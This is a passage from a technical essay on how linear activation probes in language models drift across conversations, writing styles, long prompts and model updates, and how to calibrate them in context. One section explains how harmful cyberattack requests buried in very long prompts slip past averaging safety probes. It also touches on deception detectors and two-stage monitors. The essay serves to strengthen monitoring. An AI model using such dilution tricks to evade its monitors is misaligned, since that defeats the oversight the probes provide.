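The subtraction removes any offset that the two answers share. If x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the margin is the sum of the slopes over the questions, and a negative margin means the sign is reversed.

Lampinen and colleagues first fitted a probe to questions with no conversation before them. It failed on a simple prompt in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, followed by two examples of wrong answers. By the end of this exchange, the probe scored wrong answers to new science questions higher than right ones. It may have been tracking the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally also the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day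 prompts to the training set, so that the probe had to work with and without the instruction, and used the new probe in the remaining experiments.

They then replayed two written conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. In both, the margin stayed roughly constant for generic questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). During the consciousness conversation, the scores of right and wrong answers also both moved toward "not factual", so the offset changed as well as the sign.

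The result was similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the scores flipped depending on which side the model was playing. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a language model that becomes conscious. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed somewhat weaker reversals than the largest one, and the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed.

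This is a serious problem for calibration with generic reference inputs. If a user rechecked the probe with science questions at the end of the chakras conversation, the probe would pass the check, but its readings for statements about chakras would still be backwards. The context c in the formula therefore has to include the subject of the text as well as the conversation around it.

Controls can also get worse while the readings of interest improve. Lampinen and colleagues added one more exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the user asks for a review and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions recovered substantially but did not become positive. The margin for generic questions shrank, although the model still answered 94.8 percent of them correctly.

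The study covers few conversations, and the two main ones push the model into an unusual role. Lampinen and colleagues reproduced the opposite-day reversal in Qwen3 14B, but that model's answers to the consciousness questions were close to chance even without a conversation, so they couldn't run the rest of the tests on it. It is unknown how often signs reverse in ordinary office or coding conversations.

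### Scores displaced by a question

Martorell and Bianchi found a large displacement in more ordinary conversations, about subjects such as moving house or repairing a tap. At each turn they compared two continuations. In one, the simulated user sent the next message. In the other, the user asked the model to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was from 0 to 9. They read the probe at the token that opens the model's reply, so the two readings differed only in the user's last message. They defined the displacement as

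(mean after the question − mean after the ordinary message) / SD after the ordinary message

where SD is the standard deviation. The median displacement, ignoring its direction, was 3.1 standard deviations. A question about how long the previous response was, which mentions no feelings, also moved the scores by a median of 3.1. Across all six questions they tried, the medians lay between 2.8 and 3.1.

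Asking for a rating before reading the wellbeing probe would therefore give a score far below the usual one, even if the question was about length. Subtracting a standard correction wouldn't work for every model, because the question about focus lowered the focus score by 4.8 standard deviations in LLaMA 3.2 3B but raised it by 3.8 in Gemma 3 27B.

The rating question did more than add an offset to the scores. Their spread typically fell to a fifth of its usual size, which would happen if the slope fell or if the states in different conversations became more alike. A new offset and a smaller positive slope would leave the conversations in the same order, apart from noise. But while scores at the start of two consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50, the correlation was only 0.12 when Martorell and Bianchi compared the reply to a rating question with the ordinary reply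 from the same point. Most of the original differences between conversations had been lost or rearranged, and a straight-line correction can't restore them.

In another test, they measured something closer to a slope. At 100 turns per model, they regenerated the response with an added instruction, for example to respond in the most focused or the most distracted way possible. They then deleted the instruction and read the probe on the new response. The gap between the two versions was 3.2 standard deviations for interest at the first turn and 2.4 at later turns. For impulsivity, it fell from 2.5 to 1.9. If the model followed the instruction equally well throughout, using the first-turn slope to interpret later readings would underestimate differences by about a quarter. If the instruction changed the model's interest or impulsivity less at later turns, the slope might not have changed.

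### Medical answers in four styles

Mishra and colleagues varied the wording of medical answers while they tried to keep the truth of each answer fixed. They used a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 500 questions from MedQA, a collection based on US medical licensing exams. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every pair in four styles: a textbook, a patient's plain language, a clinical note full of abbreviations, and colloquial internet English. They trained probes on the textbook style in four models and tested them on the other styles, using questions the probes had not seen. They also tested the probes on two other collections of exam questions, MMLU-medical and MedMCQA.

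The mean AUROC fell by 0.095 when the style changed, by 0.12 on MMLU-medical and by 0.21 on MedMCQA. Moving to new medical specialties, with separate probes trained on some specialties and tested on others, cost only 0.03. To relate these figures to slope, assume that the scores of correct and incorrect answers follow bell curves of equal width. The gap d between the two means, in standard deviations, then follows from

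AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

| Test questions | Mean AUROC | Gap d |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, textbook style | 0.775 | 1.07 |
| MedQA, other three styles | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| MMLU-medical | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| MedMCQA | 0.56 | 0.22 |

Under this assumption, the ratio of slope to noise falls by nearly 40 percent when the style changes and by about 80 percent on MedMCQA. AUROC alone can't distinguish a smaller slope from larger noise.

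Some of the drop on MedMCQA may come from answer length. When Claude rewrote answers, it tended to make correct ones longer than incorrect ones, so a probe could score higher by using length. MedMCQA's original answers hardly have this cue. When Mishra and colleagues trained and tested probes on MedQA's original answers, the mean AUROC was 0.653, so comparing original answers on both datasets would probably show a drop nearer 0.09 than 0.21. Rewriting MedMCQA questions as patient stories while keeping the answers made almost no difference (0.559 compared with 0.561). After Claude had rewritten the answers too, the MedQA probe reached 0.727. Mishra and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to how MedMCQA's items, especially the wrong answers, were constructed.

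The best cutoff varied widely between contexts, which AUROC does not measure. For Llama-3-8B, the probability that best separated correct from incorrect answers was 0.64 in textbook style, 0.97 in patient language, 1.00 in clinical notes and 0.04 in colloquial English. Inverting the logistic function gives raw scores of about 0.6, 3.5, at least 5.3 and −3.2. If the best cutoff lies midway between the two groups, at a_c + b_c/2, the slope would have to change by about 17 units to move the cutoff from 5.3 to −3.2 on its own, so the offset almost certainly changed. Mishra and colleagues chose each cutoff on the same 200 answers they evaluated, so the exact values are unreliable, but they found similar swings in all four models.

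Platt scaling can correct an offset and a slope, but it only cut the mean calibration error from 0.341 to 0.135. The remaining error could mean that the curve had changed shape, but it could also be mostly chance. Each test used about 100 answers sorted into ten bins, and with so few answers per bin, even perfect probabilities would show an error of around 0.1.

The probe's response can also change between sentences in the same style. One correct answer stated that a drug "is not likely to be the causative agent", and the probe gave it a probability of 0.000. Among its most confident errors, the probe repeatedly rejected correct sentences containing "not". *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) summarises an earlier finding that may explain this: a truth direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes truth with a second direction that depends on whether the sentence is negated. Adding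 negated statements to the training set separates the two.

### Dilution in long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained probes for Gemini on short prompts and tested them on requests for cyberattacks hidden in long ones. They built the long prompts by placing a harmful request before, after or between entire codebases, and some prompts approached a million tokens. A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 13.69 percent of attacks in short prompts and 99.13 percent in long ones.

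Averaging explains most of this. If k of the n tokens belong to the request and have a mean score of s₁, and the remaining tokens have a mean score of s₀, the probe returns

s₀ + (k/n)·(s₁ − s₀)

Suppose a request has 100 tokens that score 8 each, the surrounding code scores −2, and the threshold is 0.

| Tokens in the prompt | Share belonging to the request | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 8 |
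| 500 | 20% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10% | −1 |
| 10,000 | 1% | −1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | −1.999 |

If k of a prompt's n tokens belong to the harmful request, the slope of the mean score with respect to the request's score is k/n. In a prompt of a million tokens, even doubling the request's score would raise the mean by less than 0.001. A laboratory can correct for diluting a blood sample because it knows the dilution factor, but a user who doesn't know which tokens are harmful can't make the same correction because they don't know k.

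Error rates at a single threshold can't by themselves distinguish a changed slope from a changed offset. But here the probe flagged 0.87 percent of long attacks and 0.5 percent of harmless long prompts. Whether it flagged a long prompt hardly depended on whether there was an attack, as one would expect if the slope were near zero.

An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, didn't solve the problem. It missed 9.98 percent of short attacks and 87.88 percent of long ones. The probe weights each token in proportion to e^q, where q is a learned relevance score, and then averages over the tokens. For 100 relevant tokens to receive half of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, their q has to exceed that of the other tokens by ln 9, or about 2.2. In a million-token prompt, the difference has to be about 9.2 for the same 100 tokens, and training on short prompts doesn't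 require the probe to learn such a large difference.

Taking the highest token score instead of the average avoids dilution but tends to raise the offset, because a prompt with more harmless tokens is more likely to contain one that scores high by chance. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of 1,000 would on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a million about 4.9. One probe that Kramár and colleagues converted to this rule detected all of the long attacks but flagged 43.97 percent of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.88 percent of harmless short ones.

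The preferred design averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3.03 percent of long attacks and flagged 1.23 percent of harmless long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. Even the better designs did poorly in some other contexts. The window probe missed 26.25 percent of attacks that built up over several turns, compared with 8.58 percent of short attacks.

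### A changed instrument or a changed state

A probe's score can differ between contexts because the amount being measured has changed, though we have so far attributed such differences to a fault in the curve. A kitchen scale that shows 300 grams on Monday and 400 on Tuesday may have drifted, or someone may have added flour to the bowl. We can't tell which kind of change has occurred from a probe's scores alone, because for every change in the curve, some change in the model's internal state would produce exactly the same scores.

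| Change in the instrument | Change in the state with the same effect |
|---|---|
| The offset rises by δ | Every amount rises by δ/b |
| The slope is k times as large | Every amount is k times as large |
| The sign reverses | High and low amounts trade places |
| The curve bends | The amounts grow more slowly or quickly |

The third row matters most for the conversations about consciousness and chakras. Let x be 1 for an answer that the model represents as true and 0 for one that it represents as false. If the model comes to treat every true answer as false and the reverse, x becomes 1 − x and the score is

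a + b(1 − x) = (a + b) − b·x

An unchanged model would also get the score on the right-hand side if the probe's sign were reversed and its offset changed. More questions of the same kind would have the same ambiguity, so researchers need evidence other than the score.

One such source is behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues also recorded how often the model's own answers were correct:

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
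|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

The model's answers changed on the same topics as the probe scores, which suggests that the probe detected a change in the model. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role and are reluctant to call the change a new belief. On their account, the probe may correctly show what the model treats as true in that role, but it would still mislead a user who wanted to know whether the model's statements were true.

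*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a similar problem in tests where a model has to lie about its own identity. The model dropped the false identity only when given convincing evidence against it or prompts close to a jailbreak. The paper concludes that the prompt appeared to have changed the model's belief. A researcher who had used another conversation to establish what the model believed would label the answer a lie and might then blame the probe for missing it.

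Some of the probe's drop in AUROC across medical styles may also come from the model. Mishra and colleagues asked the models whether each answer was correct and recorded the probability of "Yes". The AUROC of this probability fell by 0.063 when the style changed, about two thirds as much as the probe's. If a model is worse at judging answers written as clinical notes, even a perfect probe for its judgement would separate correct from incorrect answers less well.

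The evidence for a changed instrument is clearest in the Gemini study. One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested was trained in the same way as the averaging probe, but in use it followed a running average from token to token and took the highest value. It missed 1.73 percent of the long attacks, compared with 99.13 percent for the plain average. The signal was therefore still present at the individual tokens, and averaging had hidden it. (This version also flagged 13.55 percent of harmless long prompts.)

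*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) contains a clear example of a changed offset. The study fitted a truth probe to plain statements and then used it on chats, which add markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. On new statements placed in this chat format, the probe worked almost as well as one fitted to the format. The direction was the same and only the offset differed. A few formatting markers are unlikely to change whether a model represents a geographical fact as true, so the natural explanation is that the probe's response changed. The study therefore reports differences between scores rather than their absolute values.

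Steering gives mixed evidence about the reversals. If a conversation changed only the amount of what the probe measures, steering along a given direction should still shift the answers the same way. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction along which steering made the model more inclined to answer "Yes" when there was no conversation. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it less inclined to do so, which suggests that the direction's role had changed. After the consciousness conversation, the effect didn't reverse. The experiment also doesn't directly test the scores that reversed, because they found this direction at the token before the answer, while the factuality probe reads the answer itself.

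Martorell and Bianchi favour the explanation that the emotion scores are displaced because the question changes the model's state, and they compare this with findings that asking people about an emotion can alter it. Their ratings give this some support. On average, the rating was 0.33 higher for each standard deviation increase in the wellbeing probe's score after the question, compared with 0.11 for its score before the question. Steering LLaMA 3.2 3B only from the question onward changed the rating 68 to 104 percent as much as steering throughout. Steering only the preceding response had almost no effect.

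But a question about the length of a response moved the probe's reading just as far as a question about happiness. It's hard to see why asking about length should make a model so much less happy. Both questions ask for a single digit, and the probe reads the token just before that digit. Much of the shift may therefore reflect the format of the coming reply. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the probe at this point may mix the emotional state with the rating the model is about to give. A useful control would be a question that also has a single-digit answer but doesn't ask for a rating, such as "What is three plus four?"

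*The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends scoring one frozen direction in every condition, and reporting the results beside those of probes refitted in each condition, before describing a difference as a change in the representation. In the anger example, where the concept's vector turns from (2, 1, 1) to (1, 2, −1), the frozen probe's slope falls from 6 to 3. A probe refitted by the difference of means would have the weights (1, 2, −1) and a slope of 6, which would show that the difference between angry and calm texts had changed direction but not size. If the vector had shrunk to (1, 0.5, 0.5) instead, the frozen slope would again be 3, but no refitted probe of the same length as the frozen one could have a higher slope.

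Looking at several layers can also help. Some of the probes in *The Truth Was Never Gone* tracked the true answer at middle layers and inverted only at later ones. In such cases, an inverted score at a late layer is weak evidence that the model no longer represents the truth. In the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues replayed, however, the reversal was present as soon as the probe could read factuality reliably, about a third of the way through the model. It persisted through the later layers, so an inversion confined to late layers doesn't explain it.

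When a probe's sign reverses, refitting can't show whether the instrument or the state it measures has changed, because the choice of labels already assumes an answer. If researchers label the chakra answers by what is true in the world, the refitted probe will point the opposite way from the frozen one. If they label them by what the model now asserts, the two probes will roughly agree.

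## How calibration inside each context would work

A probe's response curve can change from one conversation to the next, so researchers could run graded reference inputs in the same context as the unknown text, just as laboratories run reference samples on every plate. No published study appears to have tested this from start to finish, so the procedure below combines parts that researchers have tried separately.

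The closest published work is *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, by Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026). They built probes for six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, in Llama 3.1 8B, and showed the scores to people chatting with the model. Each score is w·h divided by the squared length of w, where w is a difference of means. On the responses that define w, the average score is therefore exactly 1 higher for responses with the trait than for those without it.

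To test the probes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, with ten for each trait at each level from 1 to 10. For every trait, a straight line fitted to the probe scores explained at least 90 percent of their variance (an R² of at least 0.90). With ten evenly spaced levels, an R² of 0.90 means that a level estimated from a score would typically be off by about one. Three people also rated 60 of the prompts, and their ratings differed from the intended level by 0.99 on average, so the intended levels are about as uncertain as the levels estimated from the scores.

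Karny and colleagues then put the scores from all conversations on one common scale instead of calibrating each context separately. This matters for one participant, who asked a role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends, found it "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible empathy rating. The probe's empathy score was negative at every turn. The researchers count the gap as the participant's error because they use the probe scores as their reference. But the same gap would appear if the conversation had lowered the probe's offset, in which case the participant could be right. Running reference inputs inside that conversation could have tested this.

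### The steps

1. Choose the concept, the range of amounts and the kind of text, such as anger in a customer's email on a scale from 0 to 4.
2. Collect several texts at each level and assign their values without using the probe, for instance by averaging readers' ratings. Set some texts aside as controls.
3. Make a copy of the conversation for every reference and every control, and put that text where the unknown text stands.
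4. Read the probe at the same layer and the same token position in every copy, such as the last token before the model's reply.
5. Fit a curve to the scores of the references in this context.
6. Convert the controls' scores into amounts. If too many of them miss their assigned values by more than a limit chosen beforehand, report no amount.
7. Convert the unknown's score and report the amount with its error, or report that it lies outside the range of the references.

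The separate copies in step 3 keep the references from affecting the unknown's reading. In a chat model, each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. If researchers placed five references in the real conversation, each would affect every later reading, including the unknown's. That effect can be large, since adding a single question about response length moved emotion scores by about three standard deviations.

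Lampinen and colleagues already added each yes-or-no question to its own copy of the same conversation, though with only two levels, right and wrong. Step 1 fixes the kind of text because they found reversals for some subjects and not for others.

The controls in step 6 should cover every level, because the average error can be small even when the error at one level is large. When Jin and colleagues requested traits at set strengths, their average error for Llama was 6.1 points on a 100-point scale, but requests for a hallucination rating of 20 produced a mean rating of 38.3.

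### A worked example

Suppose researchers run one reference at each level in a fresh prompt, and again late in a long conversation.

| Assigned amount of anger | Score in the fresh prompt | Score late in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 |

The curve from the fresh context is s = 1 + 2x and the curve from late in the conversation is s = 4 + x, where s is the score and x is the amount of anger. An unknown text that scores 5 contains 2 units of anger by the first curve and 1 unit by the second, so using the first curve late in the conversation would give twice the correct amount.

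The fresh curve would also make late texts look more alike than they are, because it would convert true amounts of 0 and 4 into 1.5 and 3.5. The two curves cross at level 3, where the score is 7, so checking only level-3 texts would not reveal the error. A late score of 3 would convert to −1, which is below the lowest reference, so the procedure would return no amount.

The late reading is also less precise. Suppose that texts with the same amount of anger scatter around the line with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 points. For a line with slope b and n references, the usual approximation for the error of a back-calculated amount is

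(σ/b) · √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where x is the estimated amount, the xᵢ are the references' amounts and x̄ is their mean. The score of 5 then becomes 2 ± 0.27 in the fresh prompt and 1 ± 0.57 late in the conversation. Ten references per level instead of one would reduce the late error only to 0.51. Most of the error comes from the scatter of the unknown text itself, which is the 1 under the square root. More references therefore can't make up for a shallow slope.

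### Standard addition applied to a text

Standard addition would replace the separate references with altered copies of the unknown text. Late in the conversation, the unknown scores 5. If the researcher could add exactly 1 and 2 units of anger to it, the copies would score 6 and 7, which gives the correct slope of 1. However, dividing the original score by this slope gives 5 units of anger instead of the true 1, because the score includes an offset of 4 points.

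Correcting this requires a blank, as it does in the laboratory. The blank here is a text known to lack anger, run in the same context. It scores 4, so the corrected calculation is (5 − 4)/1, which gives the correct amount of 1.

A harder problem is that a sentence may not add a fixed amount of what the probe measures. A microgram of cortisol adds the same number of molecules to any sample, but "This is outrageous" may add a lot of anger to a calm note and almost none to a furious one, and after a joke it may read as part of the joke. One test is to add sentence A to one copy of the text, sentence B to another and both to a third. If each sentence alone raises the score by 1 and the two together raise it by 1.3, either the amounts don't add up or the probe's response is nonlinear, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. Injected vectors add up exactly, but injecting one at the probe's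 own layer produces the same slope whatever the text contains.

Unlike a blood sample, a text can be copied without limit. Pang and Cowen call eleven additions per sample impractical because they use up money, reagents and the sample itself, but they found that four well-spaced additions could give estimates of 95 to 116 percent of the true cortisol level. With texts, the only thing in short supply is sentences that add a known amount of what the probe measures.

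*PRISM* (2026) similarly corrects the scores that language models give to texts, but without using known amounts. The grader scores each text once with the normal instructions and again with several standard changes to them. On texts that people have also rated, *PRISM* fits one rule for all texts that predicts the grader's error from how its score responds to the changes, so each text's correction depends on its own responses. A version for probes could add the same few sentences to every text and learn from human ratings how to use the resulting changes in score. It would predict a human rating, so it would still depend on people to supply the scale.

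### The search for a blank

Both methods need a blank, meaning a text without the concept, and an older technique shows how a blank works inside a context. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 classify texts after reading a few labeled examples in its prompt. The choice and order of the examples biased the answers. To measure the bias, they kept the examples and replaced the text to be classified with "N/A", which should be neither positive nor negative. With one pair of film reviews as the examples, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8 percent probability of being positive.

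Zhao and colleagues then divided each answer's probability by the probability that answer received for the blank, and chose the answer with the larger result. For a text that GPT-3 rates 60 percent positive, the results are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the answer changes to negative. On the log-odds scale, which is also the scale of a logistic-regression probe's score, the division subtracts 0.48 from every text's score. This corrects the offset for that one prompt and doesn't change the slope. They averaged three blanks, including an empty text, and raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

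But a blank input may not be neutral in every task. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When both the sentence and the question are replaced with "N/A", the model leans toward saying yes, apparently because the two strings match, so correcting with this blank introduces a new bias. Calibrating a probe for anger could run into a similar problem, because "OK." is neutral in most conversations but may be icy in the middle of a quarrel.

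### Errors that remain after calibration

With good references, the procedure corrects the offset and the slope, and with five levels it can also reveal a bend in the curve. But it gives wrong results if the references are impure. For example, if readers overlook an undertone and every reference contains one unit more anger than its assigned value, the curve still fits perfectly, but every result is one unit too low. Controls rated by the same readers pass because their assigned values have the same error.

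A probe can also respond differently to the references than to the input being measured. In the late context, ordinary emails follow s = 4 + x. If sarcastic emails follow s = 4 + 0.5x, a sarcastic email with 4 units of anger scores 6, which the calibration curve converts to only 2 units. Controls without sarcasm would not reveal this error. Laboratories call such references non-commutable, and the remedy here is the same as theirs, which is to test the references against samples of the kind one wants to measure.

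Calibration inside the context can also remove a real change in the model's state. The text without anger scores 3 points higher late in the conversation, and calibration removes those points whether the probe or the model has changed. This is right for someone who wants to know how angry the email is, but it may remove the very change that someone studying how strongly the model represents anger wants to measure.

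Karny and colleagues built their interface for this second purpose. In their simulations, a user's message moved the trait scores by 0.25 on average when the system prompt encouraged role-play, and by 0.23 when it described an ordinary assistant. They interpreted the difference as more variable behaviour. Calibrating each persona separately, with the same messages as references, would necessarily have removed this difference. A study of the model's state should therefore report the amounts from both curves (2 and 1 in the worked example), so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the choice of curve.

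### What it would cost

Reading a probe during a conversation takes almost no extra compute, but the references require extra runs of the model. Five levels with four texts each, plus six controls, require 26 copies of the conversation, one for each text. If the conversation has 10,000 tokens and each text has 100, running every copy from the start means processing 262,600 tokens, about 26 times as many as in the conversation.

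Storing intermediate results avoids most of this. All copies begin with the same text, so the model can process that text once and then only the 2,600 new tokens. Those are 26 percent of the conversation's tokens but take slightly more than 26 percent of the computation, because each new token still attends to everything before it. The model doesn't have to write a reply if the probe reads the token before it, and the run can stop at the probe's layer. Karny and colleagues read layer 11 of 32, so stopping there would cut the computation to roughly a third. Recalibrating at each of 30 turns, however, would mean processing 78,000 new tokens.

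The human ratings could cost more than the computing. With ten readers, 26 texts need 260 ratings. The amount of anger in a text can depend on what came before it, as the "OK." in a quarrel shows, so researchers may not be able to reuse these ratings in other conversations. If readers have to rate every text again for each conversation, the procedure is feasible for a research study but hardly feasible for a monitor that runs all day.

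A compromise is to calibrate a sample of contexts. Researchers could measure the curve in 50 conversations of one kind and see how much the offset and slope vary. If they vary little, researchers can use the average curve for other conversations of that kind and add the variation to the stated error.

### Decisions that need only a cutoff

The cutoff for a filter that blocks messages can be reset without assigned amounts. *Cross-Anesthetic ECoG State Decoding Fails at the Decision Threshold, Not the Representation* (2026) resets the cutoff for a decoder that uses brain signals to tell whether mice are anaesthetised. For a drug that was not in the training data, it sets the cutoff at the 95th percentile of scores from recordings made while the mice were still awake. For a probe, harmless messages from the same kind of context could replace the awake recordings.

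In the worked example, with the same scatter of 0.5 points, this rule would put the cutoff at 1.8 in the fresh prompt and 4.8 late in the conversation. About 5 percent of texts without anger would exceed the cutoff in each context. But the rule doesn't correct for the change in slope, so the filter would miss about 1 percent of texts with one unit of anger in the fresh prompt and 36 percent late in the conversation.

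A probe's cutoff can work much worse on new prompts than on the prompts used to set it. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four open models, using 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words. A cutoff that caught 90 percent of the unsafe prompts in that set caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic prompts in another set.

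Some uses don't need a cutoff. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) pairs a probe that needs little compute with a slower monitor that needs more. A user who can send only 5 percent of conversations to the second stage just has to know which ones score highest. A ranking can remain useful in a new context without recalibration. In *Legible Failures* (2026), Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari used a probe to detect when a model gives the wrong answer about an assignment stated in its prompt. They froze the probe and then changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of distraction. After each single change, the probe-based score still ranked errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models. After two changes at once, it did so in five of the six.

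Calibrating probabilities requires labeled texts from each context, though not graded ones, and may only partly correct them. After Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 combinations of model and writing style that Mishra and colleagues tested still had a calibration error above 0.05, the usual limit, although the small test sets probably inflated the measured errors. Training the probe on all four styles helped prevent the problem, raising AUROC on the three unfamiliar styles by 0.061 on average while lowering it on textbook style by at most 0.03.

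| Decision | What it requires | Cheapest adequate method |
|---|---|---|
| Block messages above a cutoff | A known false-alarm rate | Reset the cutoff on harmless messages from the same context |
| Send the most suspicious 5 percent to a second monitor | The order within one context | The raw score, if the order holds |
| Weigh the cost of a check against the chance of harm | A probability | Platt scaling on labeled texts from the same context |
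| Say how much anger changed between turns 3 and 30 | The same zero and the same steps at both turns | References at both turns |
| Say that one email is twice as angry as another | Equal steps and a zero that means no anger | References whose amounts form a ratio scale |

Displays for ordinary users belong in the fourth row, even if their designers never mention amounts. One participant in the study by Karny and colleagues compared the displayed percentages throughout the chat and noted which questions "made them swing the most". A 20-point swing late in the chat represents the same amount of change as one near the start only if the slope has stayed the same.

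### Recalibration after a model update

Before laboratories trust a new batch of antibodies, they measure some of the same patients' samples with both the old and new batches. Several studies have made the equivalent comparison for probes on old and new versions of a model, though only with two levels of a concept.

Tsatsos applied each probe, unchanged, to a chat model and a reasoning model that developers had made by training the original further. On the original set of prompts, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. If the probe measures along the old direction, a turn by an angle θ should multiply the slope by cos θ, so the old probes should have kept 82 to 86 percent of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts in the reasoning models. They kept 88 to 98 percent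 of what a newly trained probe achieved. Tsatsos suggests that part of the turn was at right angles to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score.

The cutoff held up less well than the ranking. With a cutoff of zero, the probes in the original models flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 38 to 68 percent in the reasoning models. The ranking had hardly changed, so the most likely cause is a higher offset.

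*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports the same pattern. After a model update, the probe ranks inputs about as well as before, but the false-alarm rate drifts from the 5 percent that the threshold was set to give. The drift is smaller when the update starts from a model that has already been through post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Resetting the threshold on harmless inputs restores the rate only if those inputs come from the population on which the threshold was validated.

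*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) finds that probes mostly survive quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision, but that fine-tuning often makes them unreliable. Usually the signal is still in the model, but the probe's direction no longer lines up with it. The paper recommends checking the probes after every fine-tuning, then trying a realignment that needs no labels, and retraining with labels only where that fails.

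Refitting a probe doesn't always recover all the lost accuracy. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a frozen probe across training steps and saw its accuracy fall from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe refitted at the later step reached 0.792, recovering about half of the loss. The rest of the loss suggests the information had become harder to read with a linear probe, and a new calibration curve for the old probe could not correct that.

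Updating a model can hurt a probe's performance less than changing the dataset does. In *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026), a probe for the parameters that a model fills in when it calls outside software had an AUROC of 0.986 on the checkpoint it was trained on and 0.982 on the next one. On a different dataset, AUROC dropped to 0.770 for one model and 0.711 for another.

None of these studies ran graded references before and after an update, so it is unknown whether a response curve keeps its shape. Jin and colleagues came closest by remeasuring their steering curves after an update, but they did not test how far off the old curves would have been.

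To find out how a model update has changed a probe's calibration curves, researchers could run a fixed set of reference texts through the old and new versions in the same contexts. With 26 texts and 50 conversations, that is 1,300 short runs per update. A few blanks per context are enough to correct the old curves if only the offset has moved, but if the slope or shape has changed, researchers have to measure the curves again. The comparison requires either access to the old version or scores saved from it, along with the exact contexts, layer and token position.
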